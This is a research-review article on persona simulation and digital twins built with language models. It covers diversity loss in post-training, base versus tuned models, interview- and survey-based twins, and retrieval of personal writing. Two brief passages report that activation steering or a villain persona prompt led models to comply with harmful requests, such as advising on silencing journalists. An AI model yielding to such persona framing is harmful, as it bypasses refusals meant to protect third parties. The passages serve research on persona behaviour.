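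A model asked the same question repeatedly with the same persona prompt tends to give the same answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 combinations of a persona and an opinion question, repeating each one 50 times. In 57% of the combinations, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. In 80%, it gave the same answer in more than 90% of the repetitions.

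Consistency is fine when a persona stands for one person, since people also tend to repeat their answers. But a demographic persona stands for a whole group. If the model always gave the group's most common answer on the staffing law, it would be right for Denise but always wrong for Carol.

### Which stage of training narrows the output

Typicality bias can't be the whole explanation, because models' answers also become less varied before any rater has compared them. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every training stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity.

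| Version of Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters) | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | | | −7% | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its diversity while learning from example answers, which came from just two other models. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources and lost less at that stage, but more in preference training. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model removed little. The training data therefore seems to matter as much as the training method. Some of the loss is welcome because it comes from eliminating wrong answers. That justification is weaker for prompts about contested values, where the Think version lost 78% of its diversity.

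On creative-writing prompts, the Think version's variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A builder who reads a few persona texts could therefore notice the different wording and miss that the content is similar.

Jang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked models to draw answers from a stated distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B. They measured the error as the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. After post-training, the average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 in a Llama model, from 0.20 to 0.45 in a Mistral model and from 0.20 to 0.54 in a Qwen model. The Mistral model had received supervised fine-tuning but, according to its public description, no reinforcement learning from human ratings. More training on ordinary text and code did not raise the error, which was 0.17 in a Qwen model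 trained on trillions of extra tokens of such data.

A default can sometimes be traced to specific training data. Many models overuse particular names in fiction, and one common pattern involves a character called Elias and a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced this pattern to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

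Narrowing isn't universal, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models' answers vary too much, depending on the dataset. Builders therefore need to measure the spread of their model's answers before trying to widen it.

### Sameness within and between models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that combining models from several developers would add less variety than it would if each developer's training produced a different default. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, sampled 50 answers to each from 25 models, and measured the cosine similarity of the answers, which has a maximum of 1.

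When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of model-request pairs. Between different models, the average was 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of a Qwen model gave exactly the same motto when asked for one about success and wealth for a social media page. Jiang and colleagues do not establish the cause, but mention shared data and training on other models' output as possibilities.

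Answers score as highly similar partly because they respond to the same request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models, looking only at pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request does not explain all of the similarity, but the remaining effect is much smaller than the raw scores suggest.

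Neither study has a human baseline. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may simply reflect human writing. The researchers ran a small pilot to collect human metaphors but discarded it because they suspected AI had written most of the submissions.

The evidence on personas is indirect, because both studies mostly tested default responses. One of Schaeffer and colleagues' prompts did assign a role, a poet "known for startling, unexpected imagery". This prompt more than tripled one measure of how many dimensions the answers varied in, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

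### The assistant behind the persona

A model can keep its default character while playing a role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for evidence of this inside three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant and editor to jester and ghost. They averaged each model's internal activations over its answers in each role, then looked for the direction along which these averages differed most.

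In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to reviewers, evaluators and consultants. The default assistant was about 3% of the range from the reviewers' end, but closer to the middle on the other main directions. The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default assistant's average activation and the average for the roles.

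The researchers tested the axis by steering, which means adding it to or subtracting it from the model's activations as the model wrote. When told it was a debugger and asked its name, Qwen 3 32B normally answered that it was Qwen, a large language model. With mild steering away from the assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. Models typically kept their AI identity in roles close to the assistant. A nurse who gives calm, useful advice may be such a role, but the researchers did not report results for nurses.

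Steering can make a persona seem more human without making it more accurate, since Alex Carter is fictional, like the nurse in an invented biography. Stronger steering made some models write in a mystical, theatrical style. Steering away from the assistant made the models slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't offer.

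This direction seems to exist at least partly before post-training. In the base version of Gemma 2 27B, the main directions of variation between roles were nearly the same as in the post-trained version. Steering base models towards the assistant made them write more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model towards one region of its possible characters but "only loosely tethers" it there, so a prompt can still move it away.

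### How deeply a model adopts a persona

Some models adopt a prompted persona more fully than others. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave three models the personas of Voldemort, Darth Vader, Stalin and Marie Curie. It scored how fully each model adopted a persona, from 0 to 1, by asking the model who it was and then challenging the answer, for example by telling it to step out of character. With a short persona prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35. Claude rarely refused the identity questions, but it often answered them as an AI assistant.

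A model can also adopt a name without the behaviour. GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort whether the researchers used a persona prompt, examples in the prompt or fine-tuning. But when they asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples in the prompt refused as the ordinary assistant would, while the version with the persona prompt gave advice in Voldemort's voice. Asking a model who it is, like giving it a personality questionnaire, is therefore a poor test of whether it has adopted a persona.

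These scores provide little evidence about Denise. All four characters were already in the models' training data, and most results rest on eight samples per question. The behaviour score mainly measures harmful answers, so Marie Curie scores near zero even when a model adopts her persona deeply. A model could also adopt Denise's and Carol's personas equally deeply and still portray them as the same woman. Depth matters because the default shows through a shallow persona, but it doesn't supply facts about the person.

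### Base models predict people better

The strongest test of post-training is *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), which compares models before and after post-training on real people's behaviour. It uses a dataset built for this purpose, Psych-201, which contains 25.9 million responses by 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. Participants judged whether "bunkpunk" is an English word, chose between gambles or learned by trial and error which option paid best.

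The researchers turned each participant's session into a transcript with the instructions, tasks and responses in order. A model assigned a probability to each response from the text before it. Its error was the negative logarithm of that probability, so a confident wrong prediction produced a much larger error than a less confident one.

Models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted people less well after post-training in almost every comparison. The table gives the gap in error as Cohen's *d*, averaged over experiments.

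| Comparison with the base model | Gap (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Assistants trained to follow instructions | 0.11 |
| Models trained for step-by-step reasoning | 0.14 |
| Models trained to process images | 0.07 |
| Qwen2 assistants | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 assistants | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 assistants | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 assistants | 0.16 |

The gaps are consistent but small, since by convention even a *d* of 0.2 counts as small. They were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the shortcuts and biases that people show when they reason. The post-trained models did even worse with the chat format their developers intended, so the prompt format doesn't explain the result.

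The gap also widened from one Qwen generation to the next, which means post-training removed more of the newer base models' ability to predict people. The newer assistants may still predict people no worse than the older ones, because the base models improved over the same period.

Sharpening alone would increase the error, as in the earlier example of a model that gives a 99% probability to an answer that only 60 of 100 nurses share. But the model's most likely answer would still be right for those 60. Raising probabilities to a power never changes which answer is most likely, so a model that had only become more deterministic should predict the same share of choices correctly as before.

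Binz and colleagues checked this on experiments with a fixed set of options, and the post-trained models also predicted a smaller share of the choices correctly. So post-training at least sometimes changed which response the models gave the highest probability. A reward that favours the same kind of answer from everyone could do this, as in the example where "it depends" became more likely than either persona's original first choice. Post-training doesn't have to make models less human-like, though. Further training on people's actual responses can make them more so, as with the model Centaur.

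### Personal facts barely help, even in base models

If post-training were the main reason personas sound alike, a base model should make good use of a persona description. Binz and colleagues tested this by putting a short interview before each transcript, with questions and answers that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available.

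The interview hardly changed the predictions of either base or post-trained models. Its benefit ranged from a *d* of −0.02 in a small Llama assistant to 0.02 in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. The pattern also held in experiments on development, where people of different ages are known to behave differently.

Post-training can't be the whole cause, because base models have not been pushed towards an assistant and they still gained almost nothing from the facts. This fits the argument about variance, since a few facts leave most of the differences between people who fit the same description unexplained.

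The transcripts in Psych-201 already contained each participant's earlier responses, which may have been more informative than age or education. If someone has taken nine risky gambles in a row, their nationality adds little to the prediction for the tenth. Many of the tasks, such as judging which of two patches is brighter, may also have little to do with the facts in the interview. The result therefore shows only that demographic facts and questionnaire results add little to a record of behaviour in such experiments. Political surveys show that these facts can still help when the model has no such record.

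### Would a base model or different sampling help?

A base model avoids the assistant's habits, and the Psych-201 results favour it for predicting responses, but it continues text instead of following instructions. A builder therefore has to present the task as a document, such as an interview transcript that stops before the next answer. A base model also writes less well, and in the Olmo 3 study a model acting as judge preferred the post-trained versions' stories in more than 97% of comparisons. Base versions of the largest models are often unavailable, including those of the latest Qwen generations. Base models aren't reliable samplers either, and all three in Jang and colleagues' comparison failed when the target distribution had five unequal options.

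Raising the temperature can undo sharpening, but only within limits. For a one-token answer, a temperature of *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, so a temperature of 2 exactly reverses sharpening that squared the probabilities. But Jang and colleagues found that some answers were so dominant that restoring a 70-to-30 split would take a temperature of about 17. The service allowed at most 2. A high temperature also soon makes longer texts incoherent, and it can't correct the order of the answers if training has changed which one is most likely.

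Min-p sampling discards words that are much less likely than the most likely word, so the temperature can be raised without producing as much nonsense. Jiang and colleagues tried it at a temperature of 2, and 61.2% of the pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this result is weak evidence about sampling in general, because the human ratings collected by min-p's own developers show no gain in diversity.

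Asking for several answers at once works better. In Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, the prompt asks for, say, five jokes with a probability for each. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that this increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one answer at a time, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. The probabilities may not be essential, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that asking for all the answers in one list does about as well. The drawbacks are some loss of quality in smaller models and the need to choose among the answers.

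A pollster can also skip the personas. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly what percentage of the public would choose each answer to 100 survey questions. The average error was 0.22, compared with 0.46 when they added up the answers of 100 personas. The model had more accurate information about the spread of opinion than its personas showed. But this method produces no individual respondents, so it can't be used to simulate a conversation or draft an email.

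Wider sampling has the same limit as a large invented population when the goal is to imitate one person. The answers may include both Denise's view and Carol's, but nothing in the prompt shows which view belongs to whom.

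## Giving the model a fuller record of the person

A model can distinguish Denise's view from Carol's only if it has some record of what each of them said or did. The most direct way to get this record is to ask Denise many questions and put her answers in the prompt. Researchers have built digital twins this way from interviews, questionnaires and existing survey data. Some of these twins seem to match people's answers nearly as well as people repeat their own answers when asked again, while others barely do better than a model given only demographic facts. Much of that difference comes from how the researchers tested them.

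### How builders make and test a twin

A full test needs three sets of answers from the same person. The first is the record, which goes into the prompt. The builder holds back the second, and the model has to predict it. For the third, the person answers the held-back questions again, usually about two weeks later, so the builder can measure how consistent their answers are.

Denise's prompt might contain several hundred questions with the answers she gave, then a new question and an instruction to answer it as she would. Carol's prompt would be the same except that it would contain her answers. Both prompts go to the same model, so any difference between the twins comes from their records or from chance.

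Keeping the test answers out of the prompt may not be enough, because the record can contain the same question in other words. If Denise has already said that the state should limit the number of patients per nurse, a twin that supports the staffing law has only repeated her answer. The results depend heavily on how much the test questions differ from what is in the record.

### Two-hour interviews

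For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a voice program interviewed 1,052 US adults for two hours each. Its 99-question script, taken from a sociological study called the American Voices Project, began with the person's life story and later turned to subjects such as race and policing. The program also made up about 82 follow-up questions during each interview. If someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, it might ask about their favourite trails. Participants spoke an average of about 6,500 words each.

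After the interview, participants answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, filled in a Big Five questionnaire, played five economic games and took part in five experiments. They did all of this again two weeks later. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole transcript in the prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

The twins gave the person's exact answer to 68.9% of the survey questions. Participants repeated 81.3% of their own answers, so the twins were 85% as accurate as people repeating themselves. By the same measure, twins that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology were 71% as accurate, and twins given a paragraph that the person wrote about themselves were 70% as accurate.

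The twins relied mainly on facts in the transcript. They still reached 83% when a model reduced each interview to bullet points, which removed the participant's way of speaking. Transcript length mattered less than a builder might expect, since the twins reached 79% even after the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the equivalent of 96 of the 120 minutes.

Park, Zou and colleagues have since revised the study and retitled it *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. The 2026 version compares interviews with survey answers more fully and drops 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated something in the interview script. Twins given the interview now score 83%, twins given survey answers 82%, and twins given both 86%, compared with 74% for twins given only demographics.

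In the first version, twins built from survey answers scored only 76% in a test on 100 participants, and Park and colleagues concluded that interviews were the more effective source. The revised results weaken that conclusion because the two sources perform almost equally well. Someone who already has a good set of survey answers therefore has little reason to start again with interviews, although adding interviews to the survey answers helps slightly.

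On the same survey, giving everyone the most common answer reaches about 75% of people's own consistency, so the demographic twins, at 74%, did no better than a method that treats everyone alike. The interview twins covered about a third of the distance from that baseline to the participants' own consistency, and the twins with both sources covered a little under half. These twins did capture real information about individuals, but much less than "85% as accurate" suggests.

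### Looking up an answer or working it out

An interview transcript can help a model predict a person's survey answers in two ways. It may contain the answer, as when the survey asks about employment and the person told the interviewer that a disability keeps them from working. It may also let the model infer the answer. If the person mentioned being in school, for example, the model can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor.

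Park and colleagues used another model to sort the survey questions by how often the answer could be looked up in the interview transcripts and how often it could be inferred from them. Without the 100 questions that were easiest to look up, the interview twins' score fell from 83% to 80%, while the demographic twins' rose from 71% to 73%. Without the 100 questions that were easiest to infer, the scores were 77% and 70%. In both cases, the interview's advantage shrank from 12 points to 7. Interview twins therefore do more than look up answers, but the interview helps most when the person has already talked about the subject.

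Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next* that two hours come nowhere near capturing a whole person, but seem "to be enough to gather a sense of your attitudes".

### Five hundred survey answers

Toubia and colleagues built the Twin-2K-500 dataset (*Marketing Science*, 2025) from questionnaires instead of interviews. Participants spent about 145 minutes on four rounds of questions and earned $37. Each person's record contains answers to 14 demographic questions, 279 from personality tests, 85 on reasoning and knowledge, and 34 on economic preferences such as patience and attitudes to risk.

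The researchers held back 88 questions for the test. Classic experiments on errors of judgement supplied 48 of them, and the other 40 asked whether the person would buy a product at a given price. Participants answered these questions again in the fourth round, to measure how consistent they were. The twins were about 72% accurate, which was 88% of the participants' own accuracy in repeating their answers, but random guessing reached 72% of the participants' accuracy. The study didn't test twins given only demographics, so it couldn't show how much the other 400 or so answers added.

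How the researchers presented the record made little difference. Twelve combinations of model, format and instructions all scored between 67.9% and 71.9%. A plain list of questions and answers did about as well as anything else, and a summary of the record scored 3.7 points lower. Telling the model to reason before answering didn't help.

Some of the errors reflect the default response. When asked to estimate the number of African countries in the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct answer, 54. In a choice between two gambles, every twin chose the safer one, while the people were divided. About 45% of people turned down a hypothetical vaccine that carried a risk of death but prevented a deadlier flu, compared with 4% of their twins. The records included each person's results on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but the twins did not use them to imitate that person's likely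 mistakes.

### Nineteen new studies of the same people

In the largest test of digital twins so far, Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the Twin-2K-500 participants between April and June 2025. The topics included algorithms that screen job applicants, the sharing of misinformation, online privacy and the creativity of ideas. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance. GPT-4.1 played each twin, with the person's complete record of about 128,000 characters in the prompt, and answered the same questions as the person.

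| What the model received | Individual-level accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| An empty prompt | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record made almost no difference to accuracy. Its advantage over demographics is small enough to be due to chance. Its advantage over the empty prompt is statistically reliable but only 0.014, which is less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

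The full record improved the correlation across people more than it improved accuracy. The average correlation was still only 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in people's answers, compared with about 2% for demographics. Results varied widely between questions. For a question about feeling a lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with the full record, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The record contains questionnaires on anxiety and depression, which may be why it helped so much here.

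The twins were also too alike. Although each had a different record, their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to the default response than to the person's answers, and closest (0.132 of the scale) to those of a twin given only that person's demographics. Some closeness is natural because the full record includes those demographics. But the other 500 or so answers in the record changed the twins' answers only slightly, and accuracy hardly improved, so the changes were often in the wrong direction or of the wrong size.

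Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. The scoring method may explain part of the result for moderates, since a model that gives middling answers can easily match people who also give them. In the revised interview study, a richer record narrowed such gaps. The difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted political groups was 13.8 percentage points with demographics, 8.6 with interviews and 6.2 with survey answers.

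People tend to keep the default option. The Columbia team also found that twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic published experiment but not in a new one that the researchers had designed, probably because the model's training data included the classic result. A twin that reproduces a well-known finding may therefore be drawing on that training data rather than on the person's record. This could also affect the questions that Toubia and colleagues held back, which came largely from such experiments.

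### Could a better model or format help?

Peng and colleagues tried to improve the twins by replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro. They also tried a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on the Twin-2K-500 data, and Centaur, a model trained on many people's choices in psychology experiments. None of these beat the original GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely answer. This combination had the highest correlation, 0.232, and an accuracy of 0.752.

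The twins performed about as well with a shorter record as with the full one. The researchers condensed each person's answers to about 13,000 characters, a tenth of the full length, by replacing the individual questions with personality scores and percentile ranks. A builder could therefore save most of the cost of a long prompt, at least with this kind of record.

To find out whether the model or the record was at fault, the researchers used XGBoost, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees. It can't predict answers to a question without examples, so they trained it on real answers to each test question from up to 650 participants. It then predicted the remaining participants' answers from the same records the twins used.

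XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29 even with 650 people's answers to learn from. More participants or a better method might raise it, but the result suggests that 500 answers about personality, reasoning and economic preferences contain only limited information about what someone thinks of a hiring algorithm.

The twins ranked people about as well as XGBoost did when trained on 180 people's answers to the question. Their individual-level accuracy matched that of XGBoost trained on only 75 people's answers. Twins are therefore most useful when a builder has no real answers to the new question. With a few hundred answers, an ordinary statistical model is likely to predict the remaining people better.

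### Answers from a household panel

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got a much better result using data collected for other purposes. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed German households since 1984. They took 949 questions from the 2023 round. Of these, 38 were demographic, 728 could go into the record, and 183 were for testing.

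The researchers started with the demographics, then added the other answers a quarter at a time. The table shows the results for two of their three models. For these results, the record was written as plain questions and answers, and step-by-step reasoning was turned on.

| Record | Qwen 3: accuracy, correlation | Gemma 4: accuracy, correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 38 demographic facts | 0.717, 0.299 | 0.748, 0.362 |
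| Plus 182 answers | 0.707, 0.359 | 0.705, 0.337 |
| Plus 364 answers | 0.735, 0.468 | 0.755, 0.454 |
| Plus 546 answers | 0.753, 0.565 | 0.772, 0.542 |
| Plus 728 answers | 0.767, 0.590 | 0.788, 0.502 |

With the full record, Qwen 3's correlation across people was three times that of the Columbia twins and nearly double its own result with demographics. Accuracy improved less, and the first 182 answers lowered it. Most of the gain came from the second and third quarters of the record, while the last quarter made Gemma's ranking of people worse.

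Qwen 3 had an accuracy of 0.65 to 0.66 with an empty prompt. With step-by-step reasoning off, demographics raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points over that baseline, and the full record raised it by 10.8. In the Columbia studies, the full record beat an empty prompt by 1.4 points.

Kinzinger and Hartmann expected some answers to be more useful than others, so they first added the questions on which people's answers were most evenly spread. A question that nearly everyone answers alike does little to distinguish one person from another. Adding questions in random order worked just as well. They did not test choosing the answers most relevant to each new question, which may work better.

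Raw answers generally beat a summary, in contrast to the Columbia result. On average across the record sizes, they raised accuracy by 7.2 points for the third model, Ministral 3, and by 6.2 points for Gemma 4, but by only 0.8 points for Qwen 3, which could be chance. One woman, for example, chose the lowest of six levels of agreement with a statement about getting annoyed when others distract her. Her summary stated only that she doesn't get annoyed, which loses the strength of her answer. The Columbia summaries kept exact scores and percentile ranks, which may be why they lost so little. However, raw answers took up almost three times as much space in the prompt as summaries.

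Reasoning helped two of the three models rank people better but hardly changed accuracy. It also made Qwen 3 about 21 times slower, which matters for a builder with thousands of questions to answer.

The panel twins varied about as much as real people. The ratio of standard deviations averaged 0.99 for Qwen 3, 0.88 for Gemma 4 and 1.07 for Ministral 3. The full record doesn't explain this, however, because the average across models was already 0.98 with demographics alone. Twins therefore don't always vary less than real people.

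### Why the results seem to conflict

The two teams disagree less when correlations are calculated the same way. In the first version of the interview study, the twins' choices in the economic games had a correlation of 0.66 with people's real choices. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues calculated their correlations across each person's answers. Calculated across people, the correlation is only 0.11. The interview twins' errors in the games were also no smaller than those of the demographic twins, so the two teams agree that individual prediction is weak on this task.

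Missing baselines explain another part. Toubia and colleagues' 88% looked like strong evidence for the record because there was no demographics-only result to compare it with. When the Columbia team added that comparison in the new studies, the record's advantage in accuracy almost disappeared. But missing baselines can't be the whole explanation, because Park and colleagues had a demographic baseline and their interviews beat it by 9 points in the revised version. Kinzinger and Hartmann also had a demographic baseline.

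The difference in subject matter between the record and the test probably explains most of what remains. The General Social Survey asks about work, family, religion and politics, and people who tell their life story talk about many of the same things. The Columbia studies asked for opinions about hiring algorithms and targeted advertising, but the record contained mainly personality tests and reasoning problems.

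In the German panel, the record and the test were even more alike, because the researchers split one survey at random to make both. They had removed near-duplicates, but the record could still contain dozens of answers related to a held-back question about someone's job. Most of the test questions were about circumstances, such as employment, income, migration and housing, and only about 7 of the 183 were about attitudes, values or personality. A retired person will answer many questions about work predictably, whatever their opinions.

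Kinzinger and Hartmann offer a somewhat different explanation, that the panel's answers contain more information about each individual than personality tests do. Both could be right, and their experiment can't separate them. Leaving all answers on one subject, such as work, out of the record and then testing the model on that subject would show how much of the advantage remains without closely related answers.

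The studies also score answers differently. The panel study gives no partial credit on questions whose options have no order, and the interview study gives none on any survey question. Comparing the panel's best accuracy of 0.788 with Columbia's 0.748 is therefore not very informative. It is safer to compare the gain over an empty or demographic prompt within each study, and on that measure the panel twins are still well ahead.

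### Social media posts and true trait scores

Many people have never filled in a long survey but have written a lot online. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested whether such writing can serve as the record. They used Facebook posts, typically about 870 words per person, from 125 people who had also taken a personality test. GPT-4 and three small open models read each person's posts and answered a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as that person. The researchers compared the resulting trait scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the person's own.

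The posts reduced GPT-4's average error on openness from 0.58 to 0.50 when it answered one item at a time, and Llama 3.1's error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68 when it answered all the items at once. In several other combinations of model, trait and answering method, the models did as well or better without any posts.

The study's main population baseline was a random draw from the scores of a large group of internet users. For openness, its error was 0.68, which the models often beat. But random draws predict individuals worse than the group's average does, so beating this baseline doesn't show that a model has learned anything about the author.

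The average error also doesn't show which people the model gets wrong. GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50, but its error was about 0.2 for the quarter of people with the highest scores, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the lowest quarter. Half of the group scored 4.25 or more, so a model that portrays everyone as fairly open will do well on average but badly on the least open people, whose individuality should matter most in a test of imitation.

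In a second experiment, Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models each person's five true trait scores in place of the posts. The models then only had to answer in line with the scores, without first detecting personality in someone's writing. GPT-4 did this well for extraversion and neuroticism, including for people at both extremes, and less consistently for the other traits. The three small models often did well in the middle of the range but drifted towards typical answers at one end or the other.

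So for the small models, at least, missing information isn't the whole problem, because they still didn't give the right answers with the right scores in the prompt. A builder can use the experiment to check a model, but true trait scores aren't enough to imitate a person. They help the model reproduce a test the person has already taken, but give it little guidance on what the person would think of a staffing law.

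More text didn't bring a steady improvement. When GPT-4 was given growing portions of the six longest sets of posts, its error fell for some traits and people, rose for others, and often stayed flat. The small models were more erratic, and one stopped giving valid answers beyond about 3,500 words. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, and all four models are old. But the contrast with the German panel makes sense, because each new batch of survey answers covers more of a person's life, while another month of posts may be about the same subject, such as a football team.

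Di Cursi and colleagues reported errors but no correlations across people, so their results don't show whether the posts helped the models rank people, which is where the Columbia twins improved most.

### Which questions gain most from a fuller record

A record helps most when the person's answer isn't the obvious one. Kinzinger and Hartmann sorted their test questions into three groups by how well Qwen 3 had answered them with an empty prompt. Going from demographics to the full record raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third but only 2.2 on the easiest third, where the model was already close to 90%. A builder who tests a twin mostly on questions that nearly everyone answers alike will see little benefit from the record, even if it helps on harder questions.

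The correlation across people also varied by subject in the Columbia studies. It was higher for questions about thinking skills, personality, social behaviour and people's dealings with technology, and lower for political questions and questions where one answer looks more respectable than the others. A few facts about a person predict their vote well, but the political questions included less familiar matters, such as what people think of donors who give money to both parties, and someone's usual vote is a weaker guide to those.

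Interviews improved predictions of choices in economic games the least, perhaps because a life story contains little that indicates how much money someone will give to a stranger. A personality test likewise contains little about someone's view of a policy. How much a record helps depends heavily on how closely it relates to what is being predicted. In the first interview study, the paragraphs people wrote about themselves predicted survey answers no better than demographics did, but predicted personality profiles much better. For those profiles, the correlation within each person, relative to the participants' own consistency, was 0.55 for demographics, 0.75 for the paragraphs and 0.80 for full interviews.

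Nurses disagree about the staffing law, so Denise's twin needs a record that bears on her view of it. Half an hour of questions about her workload, her managers, unions and earlier hospital reforms would probably help more than 279 items from personality tests. Her answers would be much less useful for predicting whether she would trust an algorithm to screen job applications, and the model couldn't reliably use them to predict how she would write an email saying so.

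## Giving the model samples of the person's writing

Interviews and survey answers can show what Denise thinks, but to write like her, a model needs texts she wrote. A builder can paste a few of her messages into the prompt by hand or have a program pick them from a larger collection. Samples bring a model's drafts closer to the person's writing, but in recent tests, authorship software still rated most drafts as more like the model's other output than like the person's texts.

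### Habits a writer couldn't list

Denise's text about her shifts was "12s again. fine. love the extra day off, ask me again at hour 11". If someone asked her to describe her style, she might say she keeps things short and jokes a lot. A model given that description could write, "Guess who's back on 12-hour shifts! At least I get an extra day off, lol."

That message fits the description but doesn't sound like her. Denise uses no capital letters and leaves out "I". She expresses her reluctance in a one-word sentence and doesn't signal the joke. She probably couldn't list these habits, and a list wouldn't show how often she follows each one. Five of her messages show the habits in use, and a model tends to continue the patterns in its prompt.

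### Retrieval, step by step

If Denise has only ten messages, they can all go into the prompt. If she has ten thousand emails, the builder needs retrieval. *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization* (2024) divides it into making a query, searching the person's records and building the prompt. Before that, the builder has to prepare the records, which makes five steps:

1. Store each text as a separate record, with its date, its type and the task it answered, such as the message Denise was replying to. Remove quoted replies and automatic signatures, or the model may imitate those too.
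2. Index the records. A keyword index such as BM25 notes which words each text contains and gives rare words more weight. An embedding model such as Contriever turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers even if they share few words.
3. Turn the new task into a query. If Denise wants to turn down an extra shift, the query could be her manager's request.
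4. Score every record against the query and keep the best *k*. With embeddings, the score is often the dot product, Σ *q*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, where *q* and *d* are the lists of numbers for the query and the record.
5. Put the selected texts in the prompt, followed by the new task and an instruction to write in the same style.

Neither kind of index matches records by style. A search for emails about extra shifts may return a joking text to a friend, which is a poor example for a reply to a manager. Filtering the records by type or recipient before searching avoids this.

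A builder can also skip the relevance search and take the person's most recent texts. *PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) compared the two methods on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. The model had to pick the reply that had persuaded a particular person. Llama 3.1 8B scored 26.9 with recent discussions and 25.7 with relevant ones, while Qwen2.5 7B scored 25.5 and 25.7. Without any history, Llama scored 26.6 and Qwen 27.9, so history raised Llama's score by at most 0.3 points and lowered Qwen's with either method. This task depends more on a person's beliefs than on their style, but it shows that adding history can make results worse.

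The right number of texts is also uncertain. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, got the best results with five records. With ten, average quality fell slightly, and the share of cases in which the history did more harm than good rose from 23% to 32%. *Retrieval Augmented Generation with Collaborative Filtering for Personalized Text Generation* (2025) found instead that performance improved with more retrieved texts. Liu and colleagues trained a small program to add one record at a time and stop when another seemed unlikely to help. It used an average of 510 tokens of history, compared with 931 for ordinary retrieval, and gave better results on all six tasks.

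### The LaMP benchmarks

Much of this research uses LaMP, a benchmark that pairs each new task with the same user's earlier records. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) describes LaMP's seven tasks as three classification tasks and four short writing tasks. In the classification tasks, a model predicts, for example, which paper a researcher would cite or how many stars a customer would give a product. The writing tasks include news headlines, titles of academic papers and paraphrases of tweets.

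*LongLaMP* (2024) extends the idea to longer texts (emails, abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts). It reports that personalization improves ROUGE-1 by 30% and ROUGE-L by 48% on average. ROUGE-1 counts the words the model's text shares with the person's real text, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order.

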